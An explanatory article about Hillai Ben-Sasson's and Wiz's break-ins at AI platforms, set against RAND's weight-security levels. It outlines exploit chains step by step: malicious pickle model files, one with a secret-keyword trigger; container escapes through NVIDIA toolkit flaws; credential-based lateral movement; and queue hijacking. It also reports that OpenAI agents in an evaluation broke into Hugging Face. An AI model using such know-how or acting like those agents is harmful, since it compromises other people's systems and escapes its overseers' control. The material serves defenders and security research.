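# Hillai Ben-Sasson's AI infrastructure findings and the security of model weights

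## Ben-Sasson's research and the problem of stolen weights

Hillai Ben-Sasson is a security researcher in Israel who works for Wiz, a cloud security software company. Since 2023, Ben-Sasson and colleagues have broken into, or found private data exposed at, several of the services where companies and researchers build, store and run AI models. As "white-hat" hackers, they report flaws to the provider so that it can fix them. At several of these services, they could access other customers' models. Their results are relevant to a concern in AI safety that someone could steal the most capable models from the frontier labs that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

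A staff biography at Wiz gives web applications and complex high-level systems as Ben-Sasson's specialities, and mentions a place on Microsoft's leaderboard of most valuable security researchers. The work on AI runs as follows:

- **September 2023.** Ben-Sasson and Ronny Greenberg reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private files while publishing training data. TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data* credits the research to the two of them.
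- **April and May 2024.** Wiz published break-ins at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and at Replicate, which runs models for its customers. Colleagues of Ben-Sasson led both write-ups.
- **17 July 2024.** Ben-Sasson and four colleagues signed Wiz's *SAPwned*, on flaws in SAP AI Core, the business-software company SAP's service for training and running models.
- **7 August 2024.** Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik presented the three break-ins at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. They gave a related talk, Wiz's *The Problem with AI Cloud* (2025), in San Francisco the following April.
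- **2025.** With Andres Riancho, Ben-Sasson showed how one flaw in software from the chip maker NVIDIA opened a way into a number of cloud providers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, compared what happened at three of them.
- **25 March 2026.** Ben-Sasson and Dan Segev, a Wiz field technology chief, reviewed two years of this work at the security conference RSAC, under the title *AI Security in the Wild*.

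Ben-Sasson and Riancho told their audience in 2025 that "AI security is infrastructure security". They meant that models depend on a stack of new software, including training frameworks, databases and drivers for graphics chips, and that an attacker can target any of it. They also warned against relying on containers alone. A container is a packaged program that runs isolated from its neighbours but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that isolation can give an attacker control of the host. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommended adding virtual machines, which give each customer a separate kernel, or hardened containers. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak had made both points to a reporter in 2024, so they are as much the company's position as Ben-Sasson's.

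These two pieces of advice often come with a third, that defenders should worry less about prompt injection (slipping instructions to a model inside the text it reads) and more about the machines the model runs on. Dark Reading's *Lessons From AI Hacking* (2026) attributes that advice to Segev. Ben-Sasson worked on the project and presented it with Segev, and may well agree.

Wiz has a commercial interest in this research. It sells protection for what its home page calls "every cloud and AI layer", and publicity about weak infrastructure helps to sell it. Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz on 11 March 2026, according to *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), an announcement by Google's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb. Ben-Sasson therefore now works inside a group that trains frontier models and rents out the kind of infrastructure Wiz investigates. The individual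 findings still hold up because the affected companies confirmed them. SAP acknowledged and fixed its flaws, and NVIDIA gave its flaw an official vulnerability number and released a patch. The broader claim, that defenders should pay more attention to infrastructure than to other dangers, rests more heavily on Wiz's judgement.

Ben-Sasson does not appear to have spoken or written publicly about the theft of a frontier model, catastrophic risk, or RAND, the research organisation whose work on the subject most people in the field use. The closest reference is a joke in the title of the 2024 Black Hat talk, which includes the phrase "for Fun and Weights". The abstract, Wiz's *Isolation or Hallucination?* (2024), shows that these weights belonged to the platforms' customers. Asked about the stakes that summer, Ben-Sasson described the haul in financial terms, as "unique intellectual property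 that can go for millions of dollars" (TechTarget, *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, 2024). Others have drawn the connection from this work to the security of frontier models by inference.

### What a thief of weights gets

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts billions of them until the model performs well, and their final values hold what the model has learned. The rest of the model, its architecture, is a comparatively short description of how the weights combine. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, but they are still files, so anyone who can read them can copy them.

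Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Those figures are two years old, but the gap between them explains why the weights are worth stealing. A thief avoids the data collection, the research and the cost of training, and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

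The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. When a customer uses a frontier model over the internet, every request passes through the developer's machines. The developer can log it, refuse it, suspend the account, or correct the model if people find a dangerous use for it. These controls are outside the weights, so a stolen copy does not include them. The copy will still refuse certain requests because it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can train it further to weaken those refusals.

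A developer cannot take back stolen weights. It can secure its own systems after a theft, but it cannot find and delete the copies on other people's machines or update them. By 2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and possibly a second. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. A stolen model loses commercial value as newer models overtake it, but it keeps whatever abilities it had when it was stolen, including any dangerous ones.

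People sometimes also use "stealing a model" to mean distillation, in which someone sends a model a large number of questions and trains another model on its answers. The distiller never touches the weights and, after paying for the training, gets an imitation that is usually partial. The requests arrive through the ordinary customer interface, so the developer has some chance of noticing them and can cap how many each account may send. RAND still includes distillation among the threats it considers, along with extraction, an attempt to work out a model's parameters from its responses. Its experts agreed that nobody yet knew how far either method could go. In Ben-Sasson's research, the Wiz teams reached stored files and the machines that held them, which involves neither distillation nor extraction.

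Open release is different again, because the developer chooses it. Meta, Mistral and others publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. As with stolen weights, users run the model on their own computers, which the US telecommunications agency NTIA observes limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. But a developer can test a model before release and hold it back if the results are alarming, whereas a thief takes models that the developer decided to keep. RAND leaves published models out of its framework because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

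### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND built its framework from published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The framework lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to access weights. RAND generally listed a method only if there was evidence of its use in a real attack or several experts attested to it, but it included some newer AI-specific methods because most of the experts who commented thought them likely.

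The 38 methods fall into nine categories. Four of them cover what most people would recognise as hacking:

- running unauthorised code on the target's machines;
- misusing real credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens;
- breaking the system that controls access;
- going round that system, for example through a configuration mistake or a less well guarded copy of the data.

Another category covers methods specific to AI, including distillation, extraction, exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and tampering with components that AI developers download. The remaining four are supply-chain attacks through outside vendors and software; physical access to equipment, which ranges from planting a portable device to a military takeover; eavesdropping and other hard-to-obtain access to data or networks; and human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

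Ben-Sasson's findings belong to the digital part of this list. A misconfigured link exposed the Microsoft files, and at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP the researchers got in by running their own code on the provider's machines. RAND's experts disagreed least about this part, and much more about areas such as spying and break-ins. RAND also scored an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. By that standard, a leaked password can matter a good deal without giving access to the weights themselves. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a lab may guard its main store of weights well and still have them stolen from a second copy left on a poorly protected server.

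RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 should probably stop an attacker of the third class. The levels are cumulative. The budgets below come from RAND's definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints unchanged.

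| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate, opportunistic effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; mandatory outside security reviews |
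| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave; confidential computing |
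| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

The move from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 is not designed to stop a dishonest employee. An outsider who takes over an employee's account or laptop is hard to distinguish from that employee, so SL3's measures against insiders also help against such outsiders.

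At SL4 the defender stops trusting software for the most critical protections. Confidential computing, for instance, uses features of the chip to shield the weights even while the model is running. The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being far larger than the model's written answers. If hardware caps a connection at one megabyte a second, ordinary answers still get through, but two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days of uninterrupted transmission, long enough for someone to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful with almost no side effects, and others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

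Such disputes are a reason to treat the upper levels with some caution. RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, and placed the matching defence at the lowest level where the score rose above 1. It then adjusted the results in further rounds of consultation, so the levels reflect expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some believed that SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND offers the lists of measures as a guide for security teams and does not claim that completing every item makes a system safe.

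In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that the missing pieces might take about five years to develop. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes an SL5 facility for running finished models that its authors believe developers could build today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with "data diodes" that let information flow in only one direction, and verifies the critical components mathematically. It also requires fixed software, few outside connections and tight limits on physical access. These constraints rule out many ordinary commercial uses, so the authors recommend the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Detailed engineering and prototypes are still to come.

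Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also writing for RAND, propose a parallel set of five levels for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Stolen weights can be used immediately but provide only one model, whereas a well-equipped rival can apply a stolen training method to every model it builds afterwards. Using the method requires computers, data and engineers. Training methods are also harder to guard than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation, which a cap on outgoing data would not prevent.

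Neither set of levels obliges a company to do anything. Another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares four ways to get companies to secure frontier AI: standards enforced by US law, security conditions for selling AI to federal agencies, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation. Only legal enforcement is rated high for both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply, but the study estimates that it would also cost the industry the most.

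## How one customer could reach another's models

Hugging Face and Replicate run many customers' models on shared infrastructure. In cloud computing, each customer is called a tenant, and tenant isolation is the set of barriers that stop one tenant from reading, changing or running anything that belongs to another. Some barriers separate programs on the same machine, while others separate networks or limit which accounts can open which data stores. Security researchers call it cross-tenant access when someone with an ordinary account gets past these barriers and reaches another customer's data or programs.

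Keeping customers apart is harder for AI platforms than for most cloud services. A photo-storage company only has to store its customers' files, but an AI platform also has to load and run each customer's model, a step called inference. In several common formats, a model file can contain a program, so Wiz treats running a customer's model as equivalent to running any code that customer chooses. Few customers can afford thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) of their own (Laliberte and Nachreiner, 2024, *BlackHat 2024 Day 1 Recap*). They rent time on someone else's instead, so platforms can't easily avoid having customers share hardware.

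### Model files that contain programs

Most AI software is written in Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved data, and these can include calling a function by name. In a normal model file, the functions assemble the tables of weights. A malicious file can instead name a function that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. Python's documentation warns users not to load pickle files they don't trust.

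Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face promotes as the replacement, removes this danger because its files contain no instructions to execute. Each file has a short header that lists the name, shape and number type of each table, followed by the numbers. The code that describes the model's architecture has to come from somewhere else, such as a library the platform already trusts. The security firm Trail of Bits has audited the format.

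Pickle remains in use because people are used to it. Hugging Face considered banning it and decided against it "for now". It scans uploaded pickle files, puts warnings on suspicious ones and isolates the machines that run them. It also complained that large technology and security firms had done little to help. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, has since announced a collaboration with Hugging Face and support for several tools that inspect model files.

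About a fifth of the flagged Hugging Face uploads described in *Some Models Pose Security Risk* opened a connection that could let an outsider control the computer of whoever loaded them. Many apparently came from a South Korean research network, so they may have been researchers' experiments. Warnings protect only people who read them, and when the Wiz team examined Hugging Face, the platform would still run a model on its own machines after its scanner had marked the file as dangerous.

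### Hugging Face

Wiz published its Hugging Face findings on 4 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. The researchers, including Ben-Sasson, started with a feature that lets visitors try a model on its web page. They altered a copy of GPT-2, an old public model, so that loading it would give them a command line on the machine that ran it. They uploaded the copy as a private model and requested a prediction, which gave them the command line. A later version responded normally to other prompts and executed commands only when it received a secret keyword.

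Their code was now running in a container inside a cluster, a group of machines that the software Kubernetes manages as one. The cluster was on Amazon's cloud, where each machine can get a digital identity from an internal address. Only the host machine needed that identity, but the container could request it too. To use the identity to gain access to the cluster, the team also needed the cluster's name. They guessed several times without success, but the host's identity also allowed them to list the account's machines, and a label on those machines contained the name.

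With the pass, the researchers could list the programs running in the cluster and read some of its stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. In RAND's categories, the attack began with unauthorised code and continued with the misuse of real credentials. It relied on the open identity service, which Wiz describes as a common misconfiguration or insecure default, and didn't require an unknown flaw in Amazon's software. Wiz had already used the same technique as a puzzle in a public training game.

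Wiz says the secrets proved that lateral movement was possible, from this first foothold to other systems in the cluster. Its account states that the team "could gain cross-tenant access to other customers' models", and adds that secrets in shared environments may often lead to such access. That is a reasonable inference, but it was not demonstrated, since Wiz does not describe opening another customer's model.

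The team found a separate problem in Spaces, where customers host small AI applications. A customer supplies instructions, and Hugging Face uses them to build an image, the packaged file from which a container starts. The researchers first ran code in the finished application, which was well isolated. They then ran their code during the build stage, which took place elsewhere. From there they could reach an internal store of images that also served other customers, and they could download or overwrite everything in it.

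Downloading an image would expose another customer's application and anything packed inside it. Overwriting one would be a supply-chain attack, because the customer's users would keep trusting an application that someone had replaced. Wiz reported that it had this access, but presented the tampering as something an attacker could do. In its incident record, Wiz likewise wrote that an attacker could "theoretically" have carried out the supply-chain attack.

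Wiz recommended blocking containers from the identity service and requiring a login for the image store. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues connected with the exploit. It had also started using Wiz's products to monitor its cloud, so the two companies were supplier and customer when they praised each other.

In July 2026 real intruders got into Hugging Face by a similar route. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine for processing uploads. The intruders took control of it, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several clusters over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. The company did not know at first whose AI agents had carried out the attack. In August 2026, *Brief independent investigation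 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the AI evaluator METR, attributed it to OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face had dealt with the weaknesses Wiz reported in 2024, but other parts of the platform still ran code hidden in customers' uploads.

### Replicate

Customers of Replicate, which has since joined the internet company Cloudflare, package each model in a container with the software it needs. Since customers normally upload programs this way, the Wiz researchers didn't have to hide one in a model file. They uploaded a malicious container and soon had full control inside it, but it held no credentials for the cluster and offered no easy way to reach the host.

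The researchers' container shared a network connection with a neighbouring container that belonged to Replicate. They could read the unencrypted messages between that container and a Redis database, a common type, which held customers' requests in a queue until a model was free to answer them. Redis required a password, which the team couldn't find. But the neighbouring container had already logged in, so the researchers bypassed the access system, in RAND's terms, by inserting their own commands into its open connection, and the database accepted them.

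Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that each item in the queue contained the customer's prompt, the name of the model, some details about the user, and an address to notify about progress. The Wiz team targeted a request from a second account it owned, to test cross-tenant access without touching another customer's data. It took the request out of the queue, changed the notification address to that of a server it controlled, and put the request back. The server received the prompt and then the model's answer. The team also showed that it could change the answer.

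They had therefore shown that they could read and alter traffic between accounts. Wiz also wrote that an attacker could have queried customers' private models. That is plausible, since an item in the queue specifies the model that should answer it, but the write-up doesn't describe such a query.

Wiz reported the flaw to Replicate in January 2024 and published it in May. According to Replicate's account, nickstenning's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, the company fully mitigated the flaw within 24 hours of the report. Replicate encrypted its internal traffic and removed the network privileges that had let a model's container read and inject messages. The Hacker News (2024) reported that nobody had found evidence of an attacker using the flaw.

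### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Hugging Face and Replicate had each made mistakes in their own systems, but in September 2024 Wiz found a flaw in software that many providers used. A container can't normally use its host's GPU, so providers install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, an open-source package that connects the two. Each time a container starts, the toolkit makes NVIDIA's files available inside it. The toolkit does this from the host, with the host's privileges, before all the usual restrictions on the container have taken effect.

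In one step, the toolkit makes files from one folder in the container appear in another. It first checks that no path on its list leads outside the container, then connects the files one at a time. Wiz found that the first connection could change what the second path led to. Its researchers prepared an image in which the second item was an ordinary file during the check. Connecting the first item covered the folder with different contents, in which the second item was a link to the top of the host's file system. The toolkit followed the link, and all the host's files appeared inside the container.

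The container had read-only access to these files, but it could also reach the channel through which the host receives commands to start new containers. The team used that channel to start a container with unrestricted privileges, which gave them control of the whole machine.

NVIDIA registered the flaw as CVE-2024-0132, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and issued a patch. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), a government alert, urged users to install it. NVIDIA's security team then found that the patch was incomplete, and a later release completed the fix. Wiz, which NVIDIA thanked for helping to identify the problem, withheld the technical details until that release.

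Ben-Sasson and colleagues used the flaw to test a range of providers. The abstract of their Black Hat talk, *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025), reports that all the major AI platforms they tested were susceptible, but that the escape was enough to prove cross-tenant access only "in some cases". Ben-Sasson and Riancho attribute the differences to how each provider had built its service.

After the escape at Replicate, the researchers searched the host's files for information about running programs and found the Redis password, which led them back to the queue. Replicate's fix from January 2024, encrypting the traffic, does not stop someone who can log in. Ben-Sasson and Riancho's slides list reading and interfering with prompts and answers as the "potential impact", for both public and private models. Replicate seems to have noticed this time. The speakers' abstract mentions one provider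 where lateral movement alerted the defenders, and an outside summary of the talk identifies it as Replicate and describes the data exposure as limited.

The exposure was worse at Paperspace, DigitalOcean's service for building and running AI models. Ben-Sasson and Riancho found credentials for the Kubernetes cluster on the host's disk, and when they used them to list the cluster's machines, they got 727 entries. They could also retrieve the secrets that containers used to fetch their images. The container in their published example has Riancho's name, so they again seem to have used their own for the demonstration. Their diagram of the attack shows customers' models, source code and secrets within reach. DigitalOcean does not appear to have published its own account, but the researchers say they worked with its security team on the fix.

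Wiz found a second flaw in the toolkit in 2025. *NVIDIAScape* describes a helper program that the toolkit runs on the host, with full privileges, while it prepares a container. The helper took settings from the container's image. One standard Linux setting makes a program load extra code when it starts, so an attacker could use it to load their own code into the helper. The build file for an image that does this is three lines long. NVIDIA learned of the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and published its security bulletin on 15 July. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

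Wiz demonstrated this second flaw by writing a file to a host with administrator's rights, and did not name any provider it had broken into this way. The tests on cloud providers that Ben-Sasson and Riancho presented in 2025 used the 2024 flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025) makes the two flaws easy to confuse, because it quotes Ben-Sasson as saying that "any provider of cloud services was vulnerable to our attack" just after describing the July patch.

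### Copying, querying and intercepting

Reports of this research often say that Wiz "accessed" private models, which can mean three things. Copying a model means taking its weights file. Querying means sending prompts to someone else's private model and reading the answers. The weights stay on the platform, and the access ends when the provider fixes the vulnerability, although an attacker with enough time could use the answers to train another model to imitate the original (distillation). Intercepting means reading the prompts and answers that pass between a model and its users. This exposes what people asked, which may be very sensitive, but reveals little about the weights.

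| Case | Copying weights | Querying a private model | Intercepting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Inferred from cluster secrets | Not described | Not described |
| Replicate, first break-in | Not described | Inferred from control of the queue | Demonstrated between Wiz's own accounts |
| Replicate, through the NVIDIA flaw | Not described | Not described | Listed as potential impact |
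| DigitalOcean Paperspace | Inferred from cluster credentials | Not described | Not described |

Ben-Sasson and colleagues have made larger claims in public. The Wiz abstract for the 2024 Black Hat talk says that they gained access to customers' "private models, weights, datasets, and even user prompts", but doesn't specify which of these they reached on which platform. Ben-Sasson told SiliconANGLE (2024) that the team had been "able to get access to millions of public and private AI models". This figure probably describes how many models the team's credentials would have unlocked, since the team can hardly have opened millions of files individually. It would include models at SAP AI Core, a third platform where customers' code could escape its enclosure.

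The Wiz researchers copied no models, but they might have been able to. White-hat researchers have good reasons to stop before taking a customer's property, and at Replicate the team targeted its own account. Judging by what they controlled, the evidence that they could have copied models is strongest at DigitalOcean, where they held powerful credentials for a cluster that ran customers' models. At Hugging Face they had secrets and a way to go further, but the published account doesn't show them reaching the models. The evidence is weakest at Replicate, because the queue carried requests and answers, and the weights were elsewhere.

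### Containers and stronger barriers

All these providers used containers, which rely on the host's shared kernel to keep them apart. In *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, senyuuri explains that this isolation lasts only while every kernel feature behind it is up to date, correctly configured and free of bugs. With virtual machines, a thin layer of software called a hypervisor separates each customer's kernel from the hardware. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor to reach other customers' machines.

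Microsoft's Azure Container Instances gave each customer's containers a separate virtual machine, according to a 2021 report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. When Ben-Sasson and Riancho ran their NVIDIA exploit on Azure, they got no cross-tenant access, according to the outside summary of their talk. Escaping from the container only left them inside a machine with no other customers on it. The arrangement isn't foolproof, because the Unit 42 report also described Azurescape, an attack that got round the virtual machines through the cluster's shared control server.

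Google's gVisor is a compromise between the two designs. It handles most of a container's requests in its own kernel, so few of them reach the host's kernel directly. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend it, but the flaw they found in the NVIDIA toolkit still affected it, because the toolkit ran on the host, outside gVisor's protection, and could bring the host's files into the container. Wiz found that the last step, taking over the host, needed adjustments on some versions of Linux. Wiz advises providers to assume that any single barrier has a flaw.

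Virtual machines would not have prevented everything described here. In the first Replicate attack, one container could use its neighbour's open connection to a queue that served many customers. At Hugging Face, a host's identity was enough to read secrets from the cluster. The researchers didn't break the kernel's isolation in either case, and giving each customer a separate kernel would not have fixed the shared queue or the identity's excessive permissions.

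## Leaked credentials and exposed training data

Isolating customers from one another doesn't protect an organisation's storage if the organisation leaks the credentials to it. Microsoft's AI researchers leaked such a credential in 2020, and it kept working for almost three years. At SAP, the Wiz team started with an ordinary customer's access and then found a series of credentials inside the service.

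Cases like these can involve three separate problems. Exposure means that outsiders can read private data, whether or not anyone does. A credential leak means that others can obtain a key, and the damage depends on what the key opens and how long it works. Tampering means changing files, which threatens integrity rather than secrecy because users can no longer be sure that a file is the one its owner made. A single leaked key can cause all three problems if it lets whoever finds it write to private storage.

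### Microsoft's storage link

Microsoft's AI research division ran a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that offered image-recognition models for download through a link to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. In June 2023, Ben-Sasson's team was scanning the internet for badly configured storage when it found that the link gave access to far more than the models.

The link contained a shared access signature, or SAS token. Every Azure storage account has a master key that gives full control of its contents. To share files without handing over that key, a user chooses which files a link should cover, what people may do with them and when the link should expire. The user's browser fetches the master key and uses it to sign those terms, and the signature becomes part of the link. When someone opens the link, Azure checks the signature but not the person's identity, and allows whatever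 the terms permit.

Because the link is signed in the browser, Azure keeps no record that it exists. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that administrators therefore can't list the links colleagues have made with this type of token, an account SAS, and that the storage account still looks private when they inspect it. Logs can reveal a link once somebody uses it, but administrators have to enable and pay for logging on each account. To cancel one link, they have to replace the master key, which breaks every other link signed with it. Azure also offers tokens that the owner can withdraw individually through a policy stored on the server, but Microsoft's researchers had chosen a different type.

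Their link was about as permissive as Azure allows. It covered the whole storage account and gave full control, including the right to delete and overwrite files. Someone posted it on 20 July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it to 6 October 2051.

Besides the public models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data. The data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Shir Tamari of Wiz told TechTarget that practically anyone could have found and exploited the link.

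Microsoft (2023) described the incident more mildly, saying that the link had exposed no customer data and had put no other internal services at risk. Wiz hadn't reported finding customer data either. The passwords are harder to reconcile with Microsoft's account, because it didn't explain why they posed no risk. They may have expired, or Microsoft may have changed them. Microsoft also didn't say whether anyone else had used the link, and it may have had no way to tell. Azure keeps activity figures for 93 days by default, so without extra logging Microsoft would have had no record of most of the three years.

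Microsoft rescans its public GitHub projects for leaked secrets, and the scan had already flagged this link, but Microsoft wrongly treated the finding as a false alarm. It now advises customers to use links that last an hour or less, but a public download page needs a link that keeps working. Wiz's advice to keep public files in a separate storage account fits this case better, because a mistake in the link then can't expose anything else.

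Neither company reported unreleased models among the private files. The models that visitors came for were already public, so an attacker gained nothing by reading them, but the ability to overwrite them was more serious. They were in the pickle format, which can contain executable code, and the project's instructions told visitors to pass the downloaded file to a script. An attacker could have replaced a model with a malicious copy that ran the attacker's code when people followed Microsoft's instructions. If one of those people had worked at a frontier lab, the attacker could have gained a foothold there and started looking for the lab's own weights. Wiz reported no sign that anyone had replaced a model.

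The security company Trend Micro later investigated another over-permissive SAS token at Microsoft and, like Wiz, didn't alter other people's files. Commenting on that research, Microsoft warned that using a token to open someone else's data breaks the rules of its bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting flaws, and said they can report the suspicious token instead. Such rules help explain why published findings so often describe what an attacker could have done.

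### SAP AI Core

Customers of SAP AI Core connect it to their own accounts at Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud providers so it can fetch their training data. The service therefore holds keys to those accounts. The Wiz team wanted to know whether one customer could get another's keys, and it found five flaws. Kovacs notes in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access* that the attack required only basic permissions on the platform.

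The researchers submitted an ordinary customer job, which SAP ran in a container. A program called Istio filtered the container's traffic and kept it off SAP's internal network. SAP had blocked the most dangerous settings, such as running as the system's administrator, but customers could run their programs under any other user number. Istio ran as user 1337, and its filter exempted that user's traffic, so the researchers ran their own program as user 1337 and reached the internal network. Another setting that SAP had failed to block let them look inside Istio's part of the system, where they found an access token for its central server. They used the token to read configuration files that helped them navigate the internal network.

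Several services on the network required no login. A logging server returned its full configuration on request, including keys to the Amazon storage that held logs from SAP's services and from customers' containers. Anyone on the network could also read and edit six shared file systems. They contained code and training datasets, in folders labelled with customers' ID numbers.

The most useful find was Tiller, part of an older version of a tool for installing software on Kubernetes clusters. It also accepted requests without a login. The team queried it and got credentials for SAP's internal stores of container images and software builds. These credentials allowed changes, so an attacker could have tampered with software that SAP AI Core depended on. The researchers also sent Tiller an installation command that started a container with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

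With those rights, they could read the cluster's stored secrets in plain text. Wiz's examples are keys from its own test account, for Amazon, an SAP database service and an image store, but the same rights covered other customers' keys. An attacker could have used those keys to enter customers' own cloud accounts, outside SAP's systems, and reach any models kept there. Wiz's evidence is stronger here than at Hugging Face, where it inferred access to other customers' models from the secrets it held. At SAP, it listed files in customers' folders and had full control of the cluster. Wiz didn't report copying a model, and it said the research compromised no customer data.

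Wiz first reported the problems on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the affected secrets on 16 February, but 12 days later Wiz bypassed the patch using two new vulnerabilities. SAP finished fixing everything on 15 May. Wiz blamed the extent of the damage on SAP's trust in its internal network. If the services behind the filter had required a login, getting past the filter might have been only a minor incident.

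A lab that met RAND's SL3 would not keep its weights in a place like this, because SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights and bars labs from storing them on machines shared with other organisations.

### Secrets in public code

In 2025 Wiz searched for leaked credentials at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms that includes Anthropic. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks at 65% of them. That percentage excludes the few firms not on GitHub, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) credits the research to Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy, not Ben-Sasson.

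Berkovich and McCarthy searched file histories, deleted copies of projects, logs from automated jobs, and employees' personal pages on GitHub, which ordinary scanners often miss. GitHub keeps old versions of files, so a password that a developer removes from the current version may remain in the history. One company with a leak had no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub. They found no leaks at another company, which had 60 public projects, and took this as a sign that companies can prevent the problem.

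One leak came close to weight theft. The researchers found a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a company's code, and it gave access to about 1,000 private models. The company did not allow Wiz to name it. Other keys, which belonged to the company's employees, exposed the training data for many private models.

The 65% figure counts every company with at least one verified leak, regardless of how much access the secret gave. At LangChain, for example, the leaked keys gave access to a monitoring platform and a list of the organisation's members. Wiz named only a few of the affected companies, so the survey doesn't show whether any frontier lab's weights were at risk. Still, almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no response, so some of those keys may have kept working.

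Such leaks are becoming more common. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) records 29 million leaked secrets in 2025, 34% more than a year earlier, and links AI-assisted code to a doubling of the leak rate. Attackers also look for secrets on AI systems. For Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, researchers watched intruders search decoy servers for keys to AI services. A server that passes requests to several model providers may hold a key for each. These keys let a thief query the models at someone else's expense, but not copy their weights.

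### Limits that still apply to a stolen key

A login check won't stop a thief who has a valid key, so any remaining protection has to come from limits that also apply to the key's owner.

One such limit is an expiry time. A key that expires within an hour is probably useless by the time a stranger finds it in an old file. Under RAND's SL3, nobody has persistent access to the weights, so staff have to renew their permission periodically. Expiry helps less when an intruder controls a machine that can obtain new keys. At Hugging Face, the researchers' container could request the host machine's identity at any time.

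Another is to require a second person's approval, which makes a single stolen account less dangerous. Anthropic described such a system in May 2025. To access model weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else to agree, and the permission expires automatically. At SL3, RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy of the weights, and would let no more than 20 people make copies. But the servers that answer users' questions need the weights all the time, and nobody can approve each use. An attacker who took over those servers, as Wiz took over SAP's cluster, might not need an employee's account.

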